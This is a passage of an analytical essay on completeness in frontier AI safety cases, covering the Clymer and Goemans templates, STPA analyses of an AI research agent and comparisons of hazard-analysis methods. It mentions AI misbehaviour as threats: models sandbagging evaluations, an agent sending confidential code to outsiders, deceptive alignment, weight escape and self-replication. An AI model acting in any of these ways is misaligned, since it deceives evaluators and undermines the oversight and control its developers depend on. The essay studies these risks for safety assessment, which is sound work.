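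Clymer and colleagues modelled their framework on FMEA, even though it begins from outcomes. It resembles FMEA in its later steps, where the analyst examines parts of the system in turn. It also treats interactions separately, which addresses FMEA's weakness with failures that do harm only in combination. But an analyst using FMEA traces each failure to whatever effect it has, which is how the FMEA of the invented cooling system revealed a cracked pipe missing from the fault tree. In steps 5 and 6 of the framework, the analyst asks only whether subsystems could cause an outcome chosen in step 2. The framework therefore depends on the chosen outcomes, just as a fault tree depends on its top event.

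### Do the chosen outcomes amount to "no catastrophe"?

None of the six steps is devoted to showing that the outcomes are the right ones. Clymer and colleagues expect step 2 to generate a list but give no test for when it is finished. The entries also differ in kind. A weapon of mass destruction does harm when somebody uses it, but the escape of a model's weights from a server is a hazard that has not yet hurt anyone. It matters because the developer cannot monitor a copy running elsewhere or easily shut it down.

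A developer could use the claim about weights to make a stricter division. Under the framework's definition, a macrosystem causes a catastrophe if the catastrophe would have been unlikely without the direct involvement of AI systems that belong to it or originate from it. Those systems run either on the developer's servers or somewhere else. If no weights leave, only the copies on the servers remain, apart from awkward cases such as a rival's model trained on the first model's outputs. However, "the copies on our servers will not cause a catastrophe" is most of the original claim. To make progress, the developer has to name weapons, cyberattacks, seizures of power and so on, so the argument still needs a list, one level below the division.

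Clymer and colleagues' short argument for one of Anthropic's early safety rules shows how easily a safety case can miss a threat. Anthropic had committed to securing a model's weights if the model could survive and replicate on the internet. The argument is that AI systems are likely safe if they cannot replicate by themselves, or if their weights are secure and the developer monitors their actions on the servers well enough. But a model that cannot replicate would meet the first condition without any monitoring, and it might still give a terrorist a usable recipe for a pathogen.

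A reactor has a known inventory of radioactive material, but developers have nothing like it for the harms people could do with a general-purpose model. Clymer and colleagues, citing the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, warn that safety arguments often leave out threat models and that evaluators may not notice. To guard against such omissions, they propose a procedure in which outside experts write a "risk case" against the system, so that evaluators hear both sides, as in a trial. Regulators would fund these experts so that at least as much expert effort goes into the risk case as into the safety case.

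Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence and other authorities have reviewed and rejected risk cases. But proponents originally meant risk cases to replace safety cases, and rejecting that replacement is weak evidence against using both. A risk case can't reveal an omission that its authors also miss, though it does give somebody a reason to look for omissions.

### From outcomes back to attackers' strategies

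Clymer and colleagues compare an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. If the robber is an infant, nobody needs to list the ways into the vault. An inability argument would be equally simple if developers could see so plainly that a model was harmless. In practice they infer it from tests, and to choose the tests they need to know what an attacker would try. Clymer and colleagues illustrate the path from outcome to test with three examples:

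| Unacceptable outcome | Strategy | Proxy task |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists develop a bioweapon with the system's help | Ask a chatbot for detailed instructions | Score above 50% on questions about bioweapons development |
| AI systems acquire destructive power | Earn money and replicate on the internet | Set up an account on a site for paid online tasks |
| AI systems steal the weights of more powerful misaligned systems | Break into the developer's servers through the network | Find weaknesses in authentication from a list of relevant information |

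The middle column is a bottom-up list, so the developer claims only that the red team is "sufficiently competitive" with real attackers. To support this claim, the developer has to identify who the attackers might be, what resources they have and how strongly they want to cause a catastrophe. Attackers may also find better scaffolding (software built around a model that extends what it can do). An AI system might think of something the red team did not, so the developer can test how well the system plans.

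A margin of safety compensates for some omissions. Developers test easier versions of each dangerous task, and if the system fails those too, a modest improvement in scaffolding should not make it dangerous. The margin also covers an unlisted strategy that needs the same skills at a slightly lower level, but not one that needs different skills.

Such margins have become harder to find. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) reported from his work at Anthropic that models could already "do a lot of quite scary things" without monitoring. Developers who move to a control argument still need a list, because the red team must enumerate the ways around the safeguards.

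### The cyber template

Goemans and colleagues treat cyber risk as one branch of a larger safety case. The other branches cover risk domains such as chemical and biological weapons and loss of control. They add a side claim that this breakdown is adequate, which requires that developers have identified every major domain and that the domains' combined risk is acceptable. They suggest supporting this claim with assessments by outside bodies and hazard analyses such as STPA or FMEA, but leave that work to others.

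The choice of domains affects what a reviewer will look for. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that many companies' safety frameworks focus on models' capabilities and propensities. This can obscure risks that come from how people configure a model, who has access to it and which other systems it connects to.

Within cyber risk, Goemans and colleagues separate conventional attacks from novel ones, as in Barrett and colleagues' cyber example. They give no evidence that the two categories cover every attack, because this is true by logic. Developers can list and test for familiar attacks. For novel ones, they rely on monitoring, revision of the safety case and an emergency protocol. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge two defeaters: harm may arrive faster than the developer can respond, and a company has strong incentives not to withdraw its product. A developer cannot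 withdraw a model whose weights are public, since other people hold copies.

Feakins and colleagues criticise this branch because evidence sits directly beneath the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, without an argument to connect them. The missing argument is easy to write, and Barrett and colleagues had already included one in their example, with explicit claims about detection and response time. The harder problem is that a monitoring team can respond only to an attack it recognises.

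The detailed scenarios appear under conventional attacks. Each "risk model" combines a type of attacker, a method and a target. Attackers range from novices to well-resourced states, methods include phishing and malware, and targets range from soft ones to hardened critical infrastructure. Five types of attacker, six methods and four types of target, for example, would give 120 combinations. Listing the combinations helps analysts notice ones they have not considered, but it cannot reveal a type of attacker, method or type of target that was left off the lists.

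Testing every combination would take too long, so developers examine at least the "easiest" risk models, which need the least sophisticated capabilities. If the system cannot help with those, the reasoning goes, it is unlikely to help with anything worse. This is a necessary-condition argument, and its validity depends on how the scenarios relate. Let K(e) be the capabilities that an easy scenario e needs from the system, and K(h) those that a harder scenario h needs. Failure at e shows that the system lacks something in K(e). It rules out h only if

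K(e) ⊆ K(h)

The harder scenario must require everything that the easier one requires. Neither writing a persuasive phishing email nor finding a flaw in industrial software requires everything the other does, so being unable to do one is no evidence of being unable to do the other. Developers need enough easy scenarios that every harmful scenario contains at least one, and someone has to argue that they have enough.

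The attacker's skill complicates the ordering further. A model may be useless to a novice but save an expert weeks, because the expert supplies what the model lacks. Goemans and colleagues recognise part of this problem and recommend separate tests of agents that a skilled attacker might build from the model. They also note that their framework measures whether AI raises an attacker's skill. They leave for later research whether it lets existing attackers attack more often or on a larger scale.

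### From a scenario to a test score

The template works through one risk model in full. The claim is that the AI system cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding or exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Developers test this claim with two sets of proxy tasks, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them. Both consist of capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver retrieves a string hidden in a target system. To find out what score would matter, experimenters can give the same tasks to non-experts and apprentices who have only an internet search engine.

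Several things can go wrong between the scenario and the score. Developers under commercial pressure may choose tasks that their system performs poorly on. Participants in an experiment may lack a real attacker's motivation. The evaluators may fail to draw out the system's full ability, or the system may deliberately underperform, which is known as sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues record these doubts, and at each level they add a side claim that the parts considered are enough. The grounds for the side claims vary a great deal:

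| What the developer divides | Side claim | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Overall risk, into domains | The domains are all the major ones and their combined risk is acceptable | Outside assessments and hazard analyses |
| Cyberattacks, into conventional and novel | The two kinds cover all attacks | Logic |
| Conventional attacks, into risk models | The selected risk models are adequate | Risk modelling by recognised authorities, or outside review |
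| Adequacy of proxy tasks, into tasks and thresholds | No other aspect matters | Assumption |
| A risk model, into ways of testing | The selected tests address it | Expert input |
| Failure to draw out ability, into poor effort and sandbagging | There is no other key source | Assumption |

The third row matters most for coverage, and it relies on expert authority. Goemans and colleagues relied mainly on an earlier study of cyber risk and on advice from the UK's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called. They also point out that such evidence is weakened because governments may keep known attack methods secret for national security reasons. Working with a national cybersecurity agency would help, but the public would then have to trust a list it cannot inspect.

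Goemans and colleagues do not claim to have solved this. They ask, "Have we identified all relevant risk models?", and consider this kind of uncertainty perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases. The template's main contribution is to show where the argument relies on each assumption, so that a reviewer can challenge the weakest one.

### What others have built since

By 2026 the two papers had many successors. The survey by Feakins and colleagues includes sketches of a control case, a case based on debate between AI systems, a case about scheming, and a worked example on safeguards against misuse, again with Clymer as lead author. A forum post, *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, notes that some sketches start from an objective and others from a method that might give assurance. A sketch that starts from a method can show what debate or monitoring would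 contribute without establishing which threats a full case must cover.

Decomposition can also organise research. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes how Pfau's team at the UK AI Security Institute breaks broad safety claims into smaller problems that people can study in parallel. An incomplete split has a different effect in this setting, because a problem missing from the tree may get no researcher.

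Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, judged the existing templates too narrow and produced a more general set, with classifications of claims, arguments and evidence. They explain that completeness is harder to achieve for AI than in classical engineering because developers discover what a model can do after training it, and a supplier may update the model after the safety case is finished. Their classifications deliberately overlap, so they help describe a safety case but cannot divide threats exhaustively. One pattern in their collection compares an AI system with the process it would replace. This narrows the search somewhat, since threats common to both largely cancel out, but the developer still has to find the new ones.

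Barrett and colleagues went into more detail in their 2026 case for a fictional robotics company. They divide harm from the coding agent into harm through the product's code and harm through any other pathway, so the top split is again between a category and its negation. They attach explicit side claims and defeaters to the steps below. The case is meant to inform a decision on whether to fund further work, not to show that the agent is ready to deploy.

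### Should separate risk models map the scenarios?

Touzet and colleagues doubt that safety cases can do this at all. In their account, someone writing a safety case looks for the minimum evidence needed to argue credibly that a system is safe. A risk modeller instead traces the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, then estimates how likely and how severe each scenario is. Even a perfectly robust safety case would not by default explore all the ways harm could occur. It might make matters worse through what they call "argumentative closure", where a persuasive argument hides failure scenarios that nobody examined.

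They particularly criticize substitution, which means replacing an untestable claim with a related one that can be tested. The cyber template depends on this, using poor results on capture-the-flag challenges as a proxy for an inability to help attack a power station. Touzet and colleagues argue that such approximations prevent anyone from accurately reconstructing the failure pathway from the safety case. They want developers to build scenarios with tools such as fault trees and event trees, and to assign probabilities to the steps. In one study they cite, Malcolm Murray showed cybersecurity experts increasingly difficult tasks that a language model could solve, and asked how likely attackers with such a model would be to complete a given step of an attack.

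The best reply draws on Buhl and colleagues, who concede that assessing every risk scenario individually is virtually impossible for a general-purpose system in open-ended use. A risk modeller faces the same limit, so some argument must cover the scenarios that nobody has examined. Buhl and colleagues treat a risk identification report, with its method, taxonomy and outside verification, as part of the evidence for the safety case. They also think a developer who shows that a model stays below the capability thresholds in the company's safety framework must also explain why this keeps the risk acceptable. That explanation needs a completeness claim.

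Touzet and colleagues accept that risk models can serve as evidence in this way, so there is little disagreement in principle. Their preferred tools do not show that a list of threats is complete either, as the Lewis group found when it reviewed the Reactor Safety Study's fault trees and event trees. Murray's method estimates the probability of a step already on the list but does not bound the risk from anything missing from it.

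Their complaint is a fair one about current practice, though. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reports that developers' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but describe no systematic method for identifying hazards. Buhl and colleagues' reply works only if the risk identification report contains a serious search for hazards, because otherwise the safety case just organizes whichever ones came up in a workshop.

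### Inconsistent hazards

A list of threats can be complete only if its readers agree on what counts as a threat. Feakins and colleagues find that researchers working on AI safety cases do not agree on this. Some count only catastrophes above a certain size, some include a model's ability to help create weapons, and others focus on scheming or superintelligent systems. The two templates also differ. Clymer and colleagues use "threat model" first for outcomes, such as the escape of weights, and later for strategies that many AI systems might pursue together. Goemans and colleagues instead use combinations of attacker, method and target.

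Following an international standard, Feakins and colleagues define a hazard as a potential source of harm and a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm. In their case study on deceptive alignment and weapons capabilities, they argue that developers control each danger during development, at deployment and afterwards, and they cite published research as evidence.

Their example of such an argument is about reducing weapons risk. A model's dangerous knowledge comes from its pre-training data, which is too large for developers to filter completely. Training on human feedback reduces harmful answers but doesn't eliminate them, so developers add deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. A named "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risks. These may include sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users, which training on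 human feedback can increase.

The case study is clearer than either 2024 template about who does what and when, but it does not resolve the problem of definitions. It classes deceptive alignment as both a hazard and a hazardous event, and weapons capabilities as an event, although a capability is a lasting property of a model. It also covers only two examples of many, so it offers no argument for completeness.

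Buhl and colleagues require a safety case to state its objective and scope. This partly defends the earlier work, because two cases can use different thresholds without either being defective, and a reader can see the difference. They expect early cases to cover only a few risk domains and to rely on proxies such as capability thresholds, and later cases to measure risk more directly. In regulated industries, the regulator usually sets the objective. The same arrangement for AI would also answer Feakins and colleagues' question about who decides which harms count.

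The same defence partly answers another of their complaints, that AI safety cases concentrate on deployment. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not merely because test aircraft don't crash. Buhl and colleagues do recommend starting the safety case during development and updating it after release. But a case that begins with a finished model may still omit hazards that arose from the choice of training data or method.

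A single list that mixes outcomes, hazards and strategies is hard to check for gaps, even when its scope is stated. An escape of model weights may lead to a bioweapon, so counting both as outcomes obscures the link between them and makes it hard to see which other routes to a bioweapon are missing. A developer could avoid this by listing the outcomes, the dangerous states of the system and the routes between them separately, then checking that no outcome lacks its dangerous states and no dangerous state lacks its routes.

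## STPA applied to a frontier AI deployment

Analysts who use STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis) list outcomes, dangerous states and the routes between them separately, and link each entry to the ones it could lead to. The standard guide, *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018), attributes accidents to inadequate control of a system, whether or not any part of it breaks. One of its examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose legs unfolded during descent and set off the sensors meant to detect touchdown, so the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The sensors and software worked as designed, but nobody had told the programmers to expect a false signal.

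### The four stages

In the first stage, analysts name the losses and the hazards. A loss harms something stakeholders value, such as lives, equipment or a reputation, in a way they find unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. At a nuclear plant, deaths in a nearby town are a loss and a release of radioactive material is a hazard. The wind that carries the material to the town is neither, because engineers cannot control it. Analysts then reverse each hazard to get a constraint, such as that the plant must not release radioactive material.

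The second stage is to draw a diagram called a control structure. In it, a controller is a person, team or program that gives commands, known as control actions, to a controlled process and receives feedback from it. Each controller has a process model, which is its internal representation of the state of the process it controls. An element can be both a controller and a controlled process. For example, an aircraft's braking computer controls the brakes and receives commands from the crew.

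In the third stage, analysts go through the control actions one at a time and look for contexts in which each would lead to a hazard. An unsafe control action takes one of four forms: the controller doesn't give the command, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. For example, an aircraft's automatic brakes could fail to engage on landing, engage during take-off, engage too late after touchdown, or release before the aircraft has slowed enough. Analysts must state the context because braking is necessary on landing but dangerous during take-off.

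The fourth stage is to find loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action would occur or why a correct command would have no effect. The brakes might not engage because the computer has wrongly registered the aircraft as stopped, which could happen if the measured wheel speed drops to zero for a moment during anti-skid braking. Or the computer might apply the brakes correctly, but the aircraft might still slide along a wet runway.

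### The decision to shut down an AI agent

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* applies the four stages to an AI agent. Simon Mylius wrote it during a 2025 fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. In his scenario, an AI company uses an agent to run research experiments that involve the company's confidential code, but doesn't know whether it can trust the agent. The threat is that the agent sends the code to outsiders. Mylius took the scenario and the threat from a published sketch of a control safety case, so readers can compare his results with that sketch.

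He names six losses, all to the company: intellectual property, research productivity, reputation, money, legal compliance and the ability to operate. He identifies 18 hazards and prints four of them. To keep the demonstration short, he follows only the loss of intellectual property and one hazard, that the agent sends sensitive data to outsiders.

His control structure includes the developers who use the agent, the software around it, human reviewers and a "blue team", the staff who maintain the safeguards. One of the blue team's control actions is to shut down the deployment. It can be unsafe in all four ways:

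| Form | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not taken | The team leaves the agent running while data is leaving the company |
| Taken wrongly | The team shuts the agent down although no data has left |
| Taken too late | The team delays after an attempt to send data out |
| Kept in force too long | The team keeps the agent offline after it has investigated and taken the necessary steps |

An unnecessary shutdown mainly loses the company research time, and none of the four printed hazards leads to that loss. Under Leveson and Thomas's rule, an unsafe control action that fits no hazard may mean that the list of hazards is missing one. The analyst would check the other 14 for something like "research stops without good reason" and add it if it is missing. The third stage can therefore correct mistakes made in the first.

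Mylius takes four unsafe control actions on to the fourth stage, which he chose for variety and not because they were the most serious. One is the late shutdown, which he links to 12 of the 18 hazards. In his scenario, the blue team detects an attempt to send data out but lets the agent carry on, because the company wants to finish a high-priority research task. He gives four causes:

- The company's research goals conflict with its security rules.
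- The blue team wrongly believes that closer monitoring will be enough while the agent finishes the task.
- Security staff lack the authority to enforce a shutdown when research leaders resist it.
- The people deciding underestimate the damage from a leak compared with the cost of a delay.

The attempt succeeds, and the company has a precedent for overriding its security rules the next time.

In this scenario, the team detects the attempt and has the means to stop the agent. No equipment fails, so testing the detector and the off switch would not reveal the problem. Reversing the unsafe control action gives the constraint that the blue team must shut down the deployment within a set time of detecting an attempt. To meet it, the company would have to choose the time limit and give somebody the authority to enforce it even if research leaders object.

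The cyber template by Goemans and colleagues already included this worry about commercial incentives. Mylius ties it to a specific team's decision and links that decision to the hazards that depend on it.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, a later study of a coding agent inside a generic frontier AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. Their control structure has three controllers: a software engineer, a safety and security team, and the agent, which acts on the company's code. One unsafe control action they identify is the safety team stopping the agent too late. This could happen because the warning arrives late, or because the company's decision procedure is slow even after somebody has seen the need to act. They also describe how an unnecessary stop can erode trust,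 making people less likely to order or obey the next justified one.

The agreement between the two studies is only modest evidence that late shutdown is among the main dangers. Carlucci and colleagues cite Mylius's work and thank him for his comments, so their search was not independent of his.

### Turning the results into a safety case

Mylius also gives a pattern for building a safety case from STPA results, laid out in CAE notation. He adapts the idea from earlier work that used GSN. The pattern has eight steps:

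1. Claim that the system is safe to deploy in a stated context.
2. Break this claim down by the losses that stakeholders find unacceptable.
3. Claim, for each loss, that it is prevented.
4. Argue that preventing certain hazards prevents the loss.
5. Argue that specific control actions prevent each hazard.
6. Identify the ways in which each control action could be unsafe.
7. Identify the loss scenarios behind each unsafe control action.
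8. Present evidence that mitigations are in place or that safety requirements have been met.

For the late shutdown, the argument would start with the claim that "the agent is safe to use for internal research" and work down through the loss of intellectual property, the agent transmitting data, the shutdown decision and the delay to the pressure from research leaders. The evidence at the bottom might be a written rule that lets security staff stop the agent without anyone's permission, and the results of a drill in which they did so.

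According to Mylius, a developer who follows the pattern can build confidence that the safety case "has not missed any causal factors" that could lead to a loss. This is a strong completeness claim. The pattern splits the argument from the top down by losses, hazards, control actions, unsafe control actions and loss scenarios. Each of the five splits needs its own side claim, and the developer can miss a cause at any of them.

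### How far the four questions reach

The split into unsafe control actions is the easiest to defend. Leveson and Thomas call its four forms "provably complete". A controller either gives a command or does not. If it does, the timing or duration may be wrong, and any other fault, such as braking too weakly or on one side only, counts as giving the command wrongly. The split is exhaustive by logic, like the split into "misuse" and "not misuse", but it is far more useful because analysts apply it to one command at a time. For example, people who know a company can say a good deal about why its security team might act late.

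The guarantee covers only the control actions in the diagram. Carlucci and colleagues list seven, which gives 28 combinations of action and form, and they find 22 unsafe control actions. They leave the wrong-duration column blank for all seven. For the stop command, this follows the handbook's rules, because a one-off command has no duration. Leveson and Thomas explain that the problem will turn up under the opposite command, so a device left off too long appears as a late "power on". But the seven control actions do not include restarting the agent, so an over-long shutdown, one of Mylius's four cases, appears nowhere in the later study.

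This gap does little harm, and Carlucci and colleagues state that they cover only some of the unsafe control actions a full analysis would find. But a more dangerous omission could arise in the same way. When analysts leave out a control action, they also skip all four questions about it, and the table has no empty cell for a reviewer to notice.

The analysis can also leave out a whole controller. Mylius lists 13 entities inside the company, from the agent to the human reviewers, but not the research leaders whose resistance delays the shutdown. They appear only in the fourth stage, as part of the explanation for someone else's mistake. Nothing in the list therefore prompts an analyst to ask the four questions about the leaders' own decisions, such as setting a deadline or overruling the blue team.

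Leveson and Thomas expect gaps, so they let analysts begin with an incomplete control structure and improve it as later stages show what is missing. Mylius's scenario reveals one such gap, and an analyst could now add the research leaders and repeat the third stage. But this correction works only when the missing controller appears in somebody's scenario, so analysts would still miss a controller whom nobody on the team thinks to mention.

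Outsiders are in a worse position, because they may not know who the controllers are. Carlucci and colleagues also used a related method, designed for early concepts, to work out who controls what from developers' safety frameworks, risk reports and the law. They built a second, more detailed model with 15 controllers and found no named controller for four control actions, including pausing or restricting a model and reporting incidents to a regulator. The documents name an executive who may authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but nobody with the matching authority to cut a deployment back. Companies may well have assigned these jobs privately, but until they say so publicly, an outside reviewer cannot examine why the person responsible for a shutdown might hesitate.

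Some AI systems may not fit the diagram at all. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, wrote prompts to help analysts find causes specific to AI. They point out that an AI system can be both a controller and a controlled process, which STPA handles without difficulty. But they worked with a simple arrangement of one controller and one process, and they say they have not yet fully addressed systems of many agents, AI that modifies its own training, or systems with no single controller. In such systems, the lines of control may change during operation, so a diagram that was accurate at deployment could soon omit the most important control actions.

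### Hazards and losses chosen in advance

Analysts decide which losses and hazards to consider before they ask any of the four questions. Mylius assumes that the company has a threat model and takes his 18 hazards from it. The later stages may reveal a hazard that the threat model omits, as with the unnecessary shutdown, but only if some control action in the diagram leads to it.

His hazards also depart from the handbook's advice. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten, because gaps are harder to notice in a long list. They also advise against naming individual components, because analysts can then easily overlook other causes. All four of Mylius's printed hazards name the agent. A broader wording, such as "confidential code leaves the company without permission", would also cover an employee who copies files and a misconfigured server.

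Mylius deliberately limits his study to the agent, which is reasonable for a demonstration. But in the third step of his pattern, the developer claims to have prevented the loss of intellectual property altogether, and hazards that concern only the agent cannot support that claim. The developer would have to narrow the claim to losses caused by the agent, or add hazards for the other ways intellectual property could be lost.

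The choice of losses limits the result even more. In both studies, all six losses fall on the developer. Carlucci and colleagues count deaths and the loss of control over critical infrastructure as losses to society, which they treat as a separate, higher-level stakeholder. They include only the developer's losses to give the system a clear boundary. A developer who built a safety case on such a list could complete all eight steps without considering whether the agent might help someone make a weapon.

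STPA does not require this restriction, because the handbook allows any loss that any stakeholder finds unacceptable. Mylius himself gives damage to national security as an example of what a full analysis might add. But adding losses to the public greatly enlarges the control structure, because it must then include the people and institutions that could cause or prevent those losses, such as criminals, hospitals and governments. The developer knows much less about most of this larger structure.

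### Why the search for scenarios has no natural end

The last split, into loss scenarios, is the hardest to complete. The handbook lists many possible causes, including failed sensors, outdated beliefs, badly written procedures and conflicting orders. In an appendix on finding such causes, Leveson calls her guidance "almost surely incomplete" and warns readers not to use it as a checklist.

Thomas has since tried to give this stage more structure. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a formal approach, and one of its stated goals is to let analysts review whether their scenarios are complete and find gaps. Carlucci and colleagues, who used it, describe four classes of scenario:

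- The controller has correct feedback but still acts unsafely.
- The controller acts unsafely because its feedback is wrong or late.
- The controller gives the right command, but the command does not reach the process properly.
- The right command arrives, but the process does not respond as expected.

Mylius's late shutdown belongs to the first class because the blue team knows about the attempt, while a shutdown delayed by a slow warning belongs to the second. An analyst who has considered only slow warnings can see that the first class is empty and ask why a well-informed team might wait. This is an improvement on an unstructured search, but once a class contains one scenario, the method doesn't show whether there are others.

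Even a small system takes considerable work to analyze. Carlucci and colleagues had 88 combinations of 22 unsafe control actions and four classes. A language model generated about 250 scenarios, an average of just under three per combination, and a separate copy of the model grouped them into 35 general patterns. The researchers describe the result as a set of candidates, not a complete list, and warn that help from a language model can skew which scenarios people consider. Three scenarios may be plenty for some combinations and far too few for others, and readers can't tell which from the total.

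If developers rely on AI for this work, the AI tool becomes another possible source of omissions. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI-assisted safety tools. Its control structure includes the language model, the software that checks the model's output, and an on-call engineer. Its hazards include an unlogged call to the model and a report emailed before its validation errors are resolved. Either could weaken a safety case even if the system it describes has not changed. This analysis has the same limits as any other STPA, because it also depends on someone's choice of which controllers to include.

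Carlucci and colleagues say that other analysts working from the same documents would plausibly draw a different control structure and find other hazards. They regard this as normal for methods that rely on judgement, and argue that such methods are meant to make the judgements open to audit. That is a fair defence of STPA as a way of working, but a single analysis cannot justify confidence that no cause is missing, because a second team might find one.

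### Traceability, updating and cross-checking

Mylius has three replies that do not depend on completeness, the first of which is traceability. Each entry links to the ones above it, so a reviewer who doubts a mitigation can find out which losses it is supposed to prevent. A reviewer can also see that a listed control action has no entry for late timing and ask why, whereas the minutes of a workshop would not show such a gap. Mylius is right on the narrower point that it is difficult to verify how much a search has covered without a systematic method.

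The second reply is that the links make a safety case easier to update. Suppose the company replaces the blue team's decision with an automatic rule that shuts down the agent after any alarm. Pressure from research leaders would no longer delay individual shutdowns, though they might press for a less sensitive alarm. Unnecessary shutdowns would probably become more common. An analyst can go straight to the four entries for the shutdown decision, revise them and follow the links to every claim that relied on them.

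Someone has to notice a change before they can reopen the analysis. Using a third method, Carlucci and colleagues found that safeguards can weaken through small, individually reasonable everyday adjustments, and none of these would obviously prompt anyone to reopen it.

The third reply is that developers can use STPA to check a safety case they have already written. This is the most convincing use, because the check only has to find one important omission to succeed, not prove that there are no others. Mylius found several causes that the original control sketch had not made explicit. The comparison makes STPA look slightly better than it is, since the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, and he accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

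Mylius cites better evidence from a pilot at Google, in which two engineers working part-time for five months used STPA to study the reliability of a service. They identified defects, and finding these at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The system was real, but its engineers understood it far better than anyone understands a frontier model.

Developers can also turn STPA's results into rules that software enforces. Doshi, Kang and Hong (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, propose this for agents that use tools such as databases and other programs. Such an agent might leak sensitive data or overwrite important records. They use STPA to identify hazards and derive safety requirements, then write the requirements as formal specifications of where data may flow and in what order the agent may use its tools.

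Such a rule can protect against scenarios the analysts never thought of. If software prevents confidential records from reaching any tool that sends messages outside the company, it blocks every leak by that route, whether the cause is a hostile agent, a confused one or a careless instruction from an employee. The developer then has to show that the rule works and that it covers every tool that can send data out. A list of those tools is much shorter than a list of all the reasons an agent might leak something.

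## Studies that ran rival methods on the same system

Mylius accepted that another systematic method might have found the same causes as his STPA. Researchers can learn whether one method misses less than another only by applying both to the same system. Most who have done so compared STPA with FMEA, which works up from component failures, or with fault trees, which work down from an unwanted event.

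### Counting what each method turns up

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. The groups analysed a train's door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and the system that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision. Each group used all three methods, but each on a different system, so nobody analysed the same system twice. The researchers counted software safety requirements, which are rules the software must follow to keep the system safe. These are the averages:

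| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of requirement types | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

Per hour of work, the STPA groups reported about 23% of the requirements, against 21% for FMEA and 16% for fault trees. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner still call fault trees and FMEA more efficient, because those methods took less time. The STPA groups were close to the two-hour limit for each task, so they might have reported more requirements with extra time.

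The first column of percentages is less informative than it looks, because it adds up to 100%. If the total counted each requirement only once, the column would exceed 100% whenever two methods led to the same requirement. Either the groups had no requirements in common, which is hard to believe for three analyses of the same train door, or the total counts shared requirements more than once. In the second case, three groups with identical and perfect lists would each have scored 33%. The percentages therefore don't show how much the lists overlapped. They also rest on only nine lists, three per method, because each group submitted one joint list per task.

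*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) found that the two methods performed almost equally well on a car's collision avoidance system, which warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes automatically if the driver does not respond. Sulaman had applied STPA to the system in an earlier study. Beer then applied FMEA, working from the same documents without looking at Sulaman's results. They did not time the work precisely but estimated afterwards that both analyses took about the same time.

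A developer who had used either method alone would have missed something serious. Sulaman listed 22 hazards using STPA, and Beer listed 21 using FMEA. They counted 13 in common, so of the 30 distinct hazards, nine came only from STPA and eight only from FMEA. Automatic braking set off by a false signal was only on the STPA list. The FMEA list added an attacker posing as a measuring device and a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking. Beer scored the switching failure as high as any risk on his list.

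Each method had only one analyst, so any difference in results could come from the analyst rather than the method. Beer had 20 years of experience in industry and Sulaman about five in research, and a different pair might have reversed the result. The count also depends on how finely each analyst divides the hazards, since in two places one entry on Sulaman's list corresponds to two on Beer's. The kinds of hazard are therefore more informative than the totals. Beer's list had about as many software hazards as Sulaman's, although STPA's proponents claim an advantage there. Sulaman's analysis did give more detailed causes, especially for communication errors.

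### Checking the lists against real incidents

A list of real incidents is a better test of a method than a rival analyst's list, provided the analysts have not seen it. The US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored such a test, reported in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024). About 20 specialists from aviation regulators, NASA and the UN's civil aviation agency learned STPA and applied it to aircraft systems that had already passed the standard safety assessments. They saw what had gone wrong with those systems in service only after they had applied the method.

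One of the systems was software that shuts down an engine stuck at high thrust on the ground. The slides *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation* (vanHoudt and Thomas, 2025) report that the specialists found several ways it could shut down both engines at the wrong moment. In one, nothing had failed, but three systems interacted badly if the pilot moved the thrust levers faster than usual under certain conditions. Software of this type had stopped both engines of an aircraft in 2016 and again in 2018. In the 2018 case, the aircraft was left stuck on the runway after landing, and mechanics could find no broken part. According to the slides, the flaws behind both events exactly matched the STPA findings.

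This is good evidence that the standard process missed a dangerous flaw and that people using STPA could find it. It is much weaker evidence about how many flaws STPA misses. Both events involved the same type of software, so they amount to little more than one test, and a method that finds half of all dangerous flaws would pass a single test half the time. Judging a method by past incidents also leaves out flaws that have not yet caused one.

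Thomas and Van Houdt do not report how many hazards each method found, how far the findings overlapped or how long each method took. Their main results are survey answers. For example, 69% of the specialists thought STPA would catch the problems of the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice, and a quarter gave no answer. These are informed opinions, but the specialists had just been taught STPA, and a co-author of the STPA handbook helped write the report.

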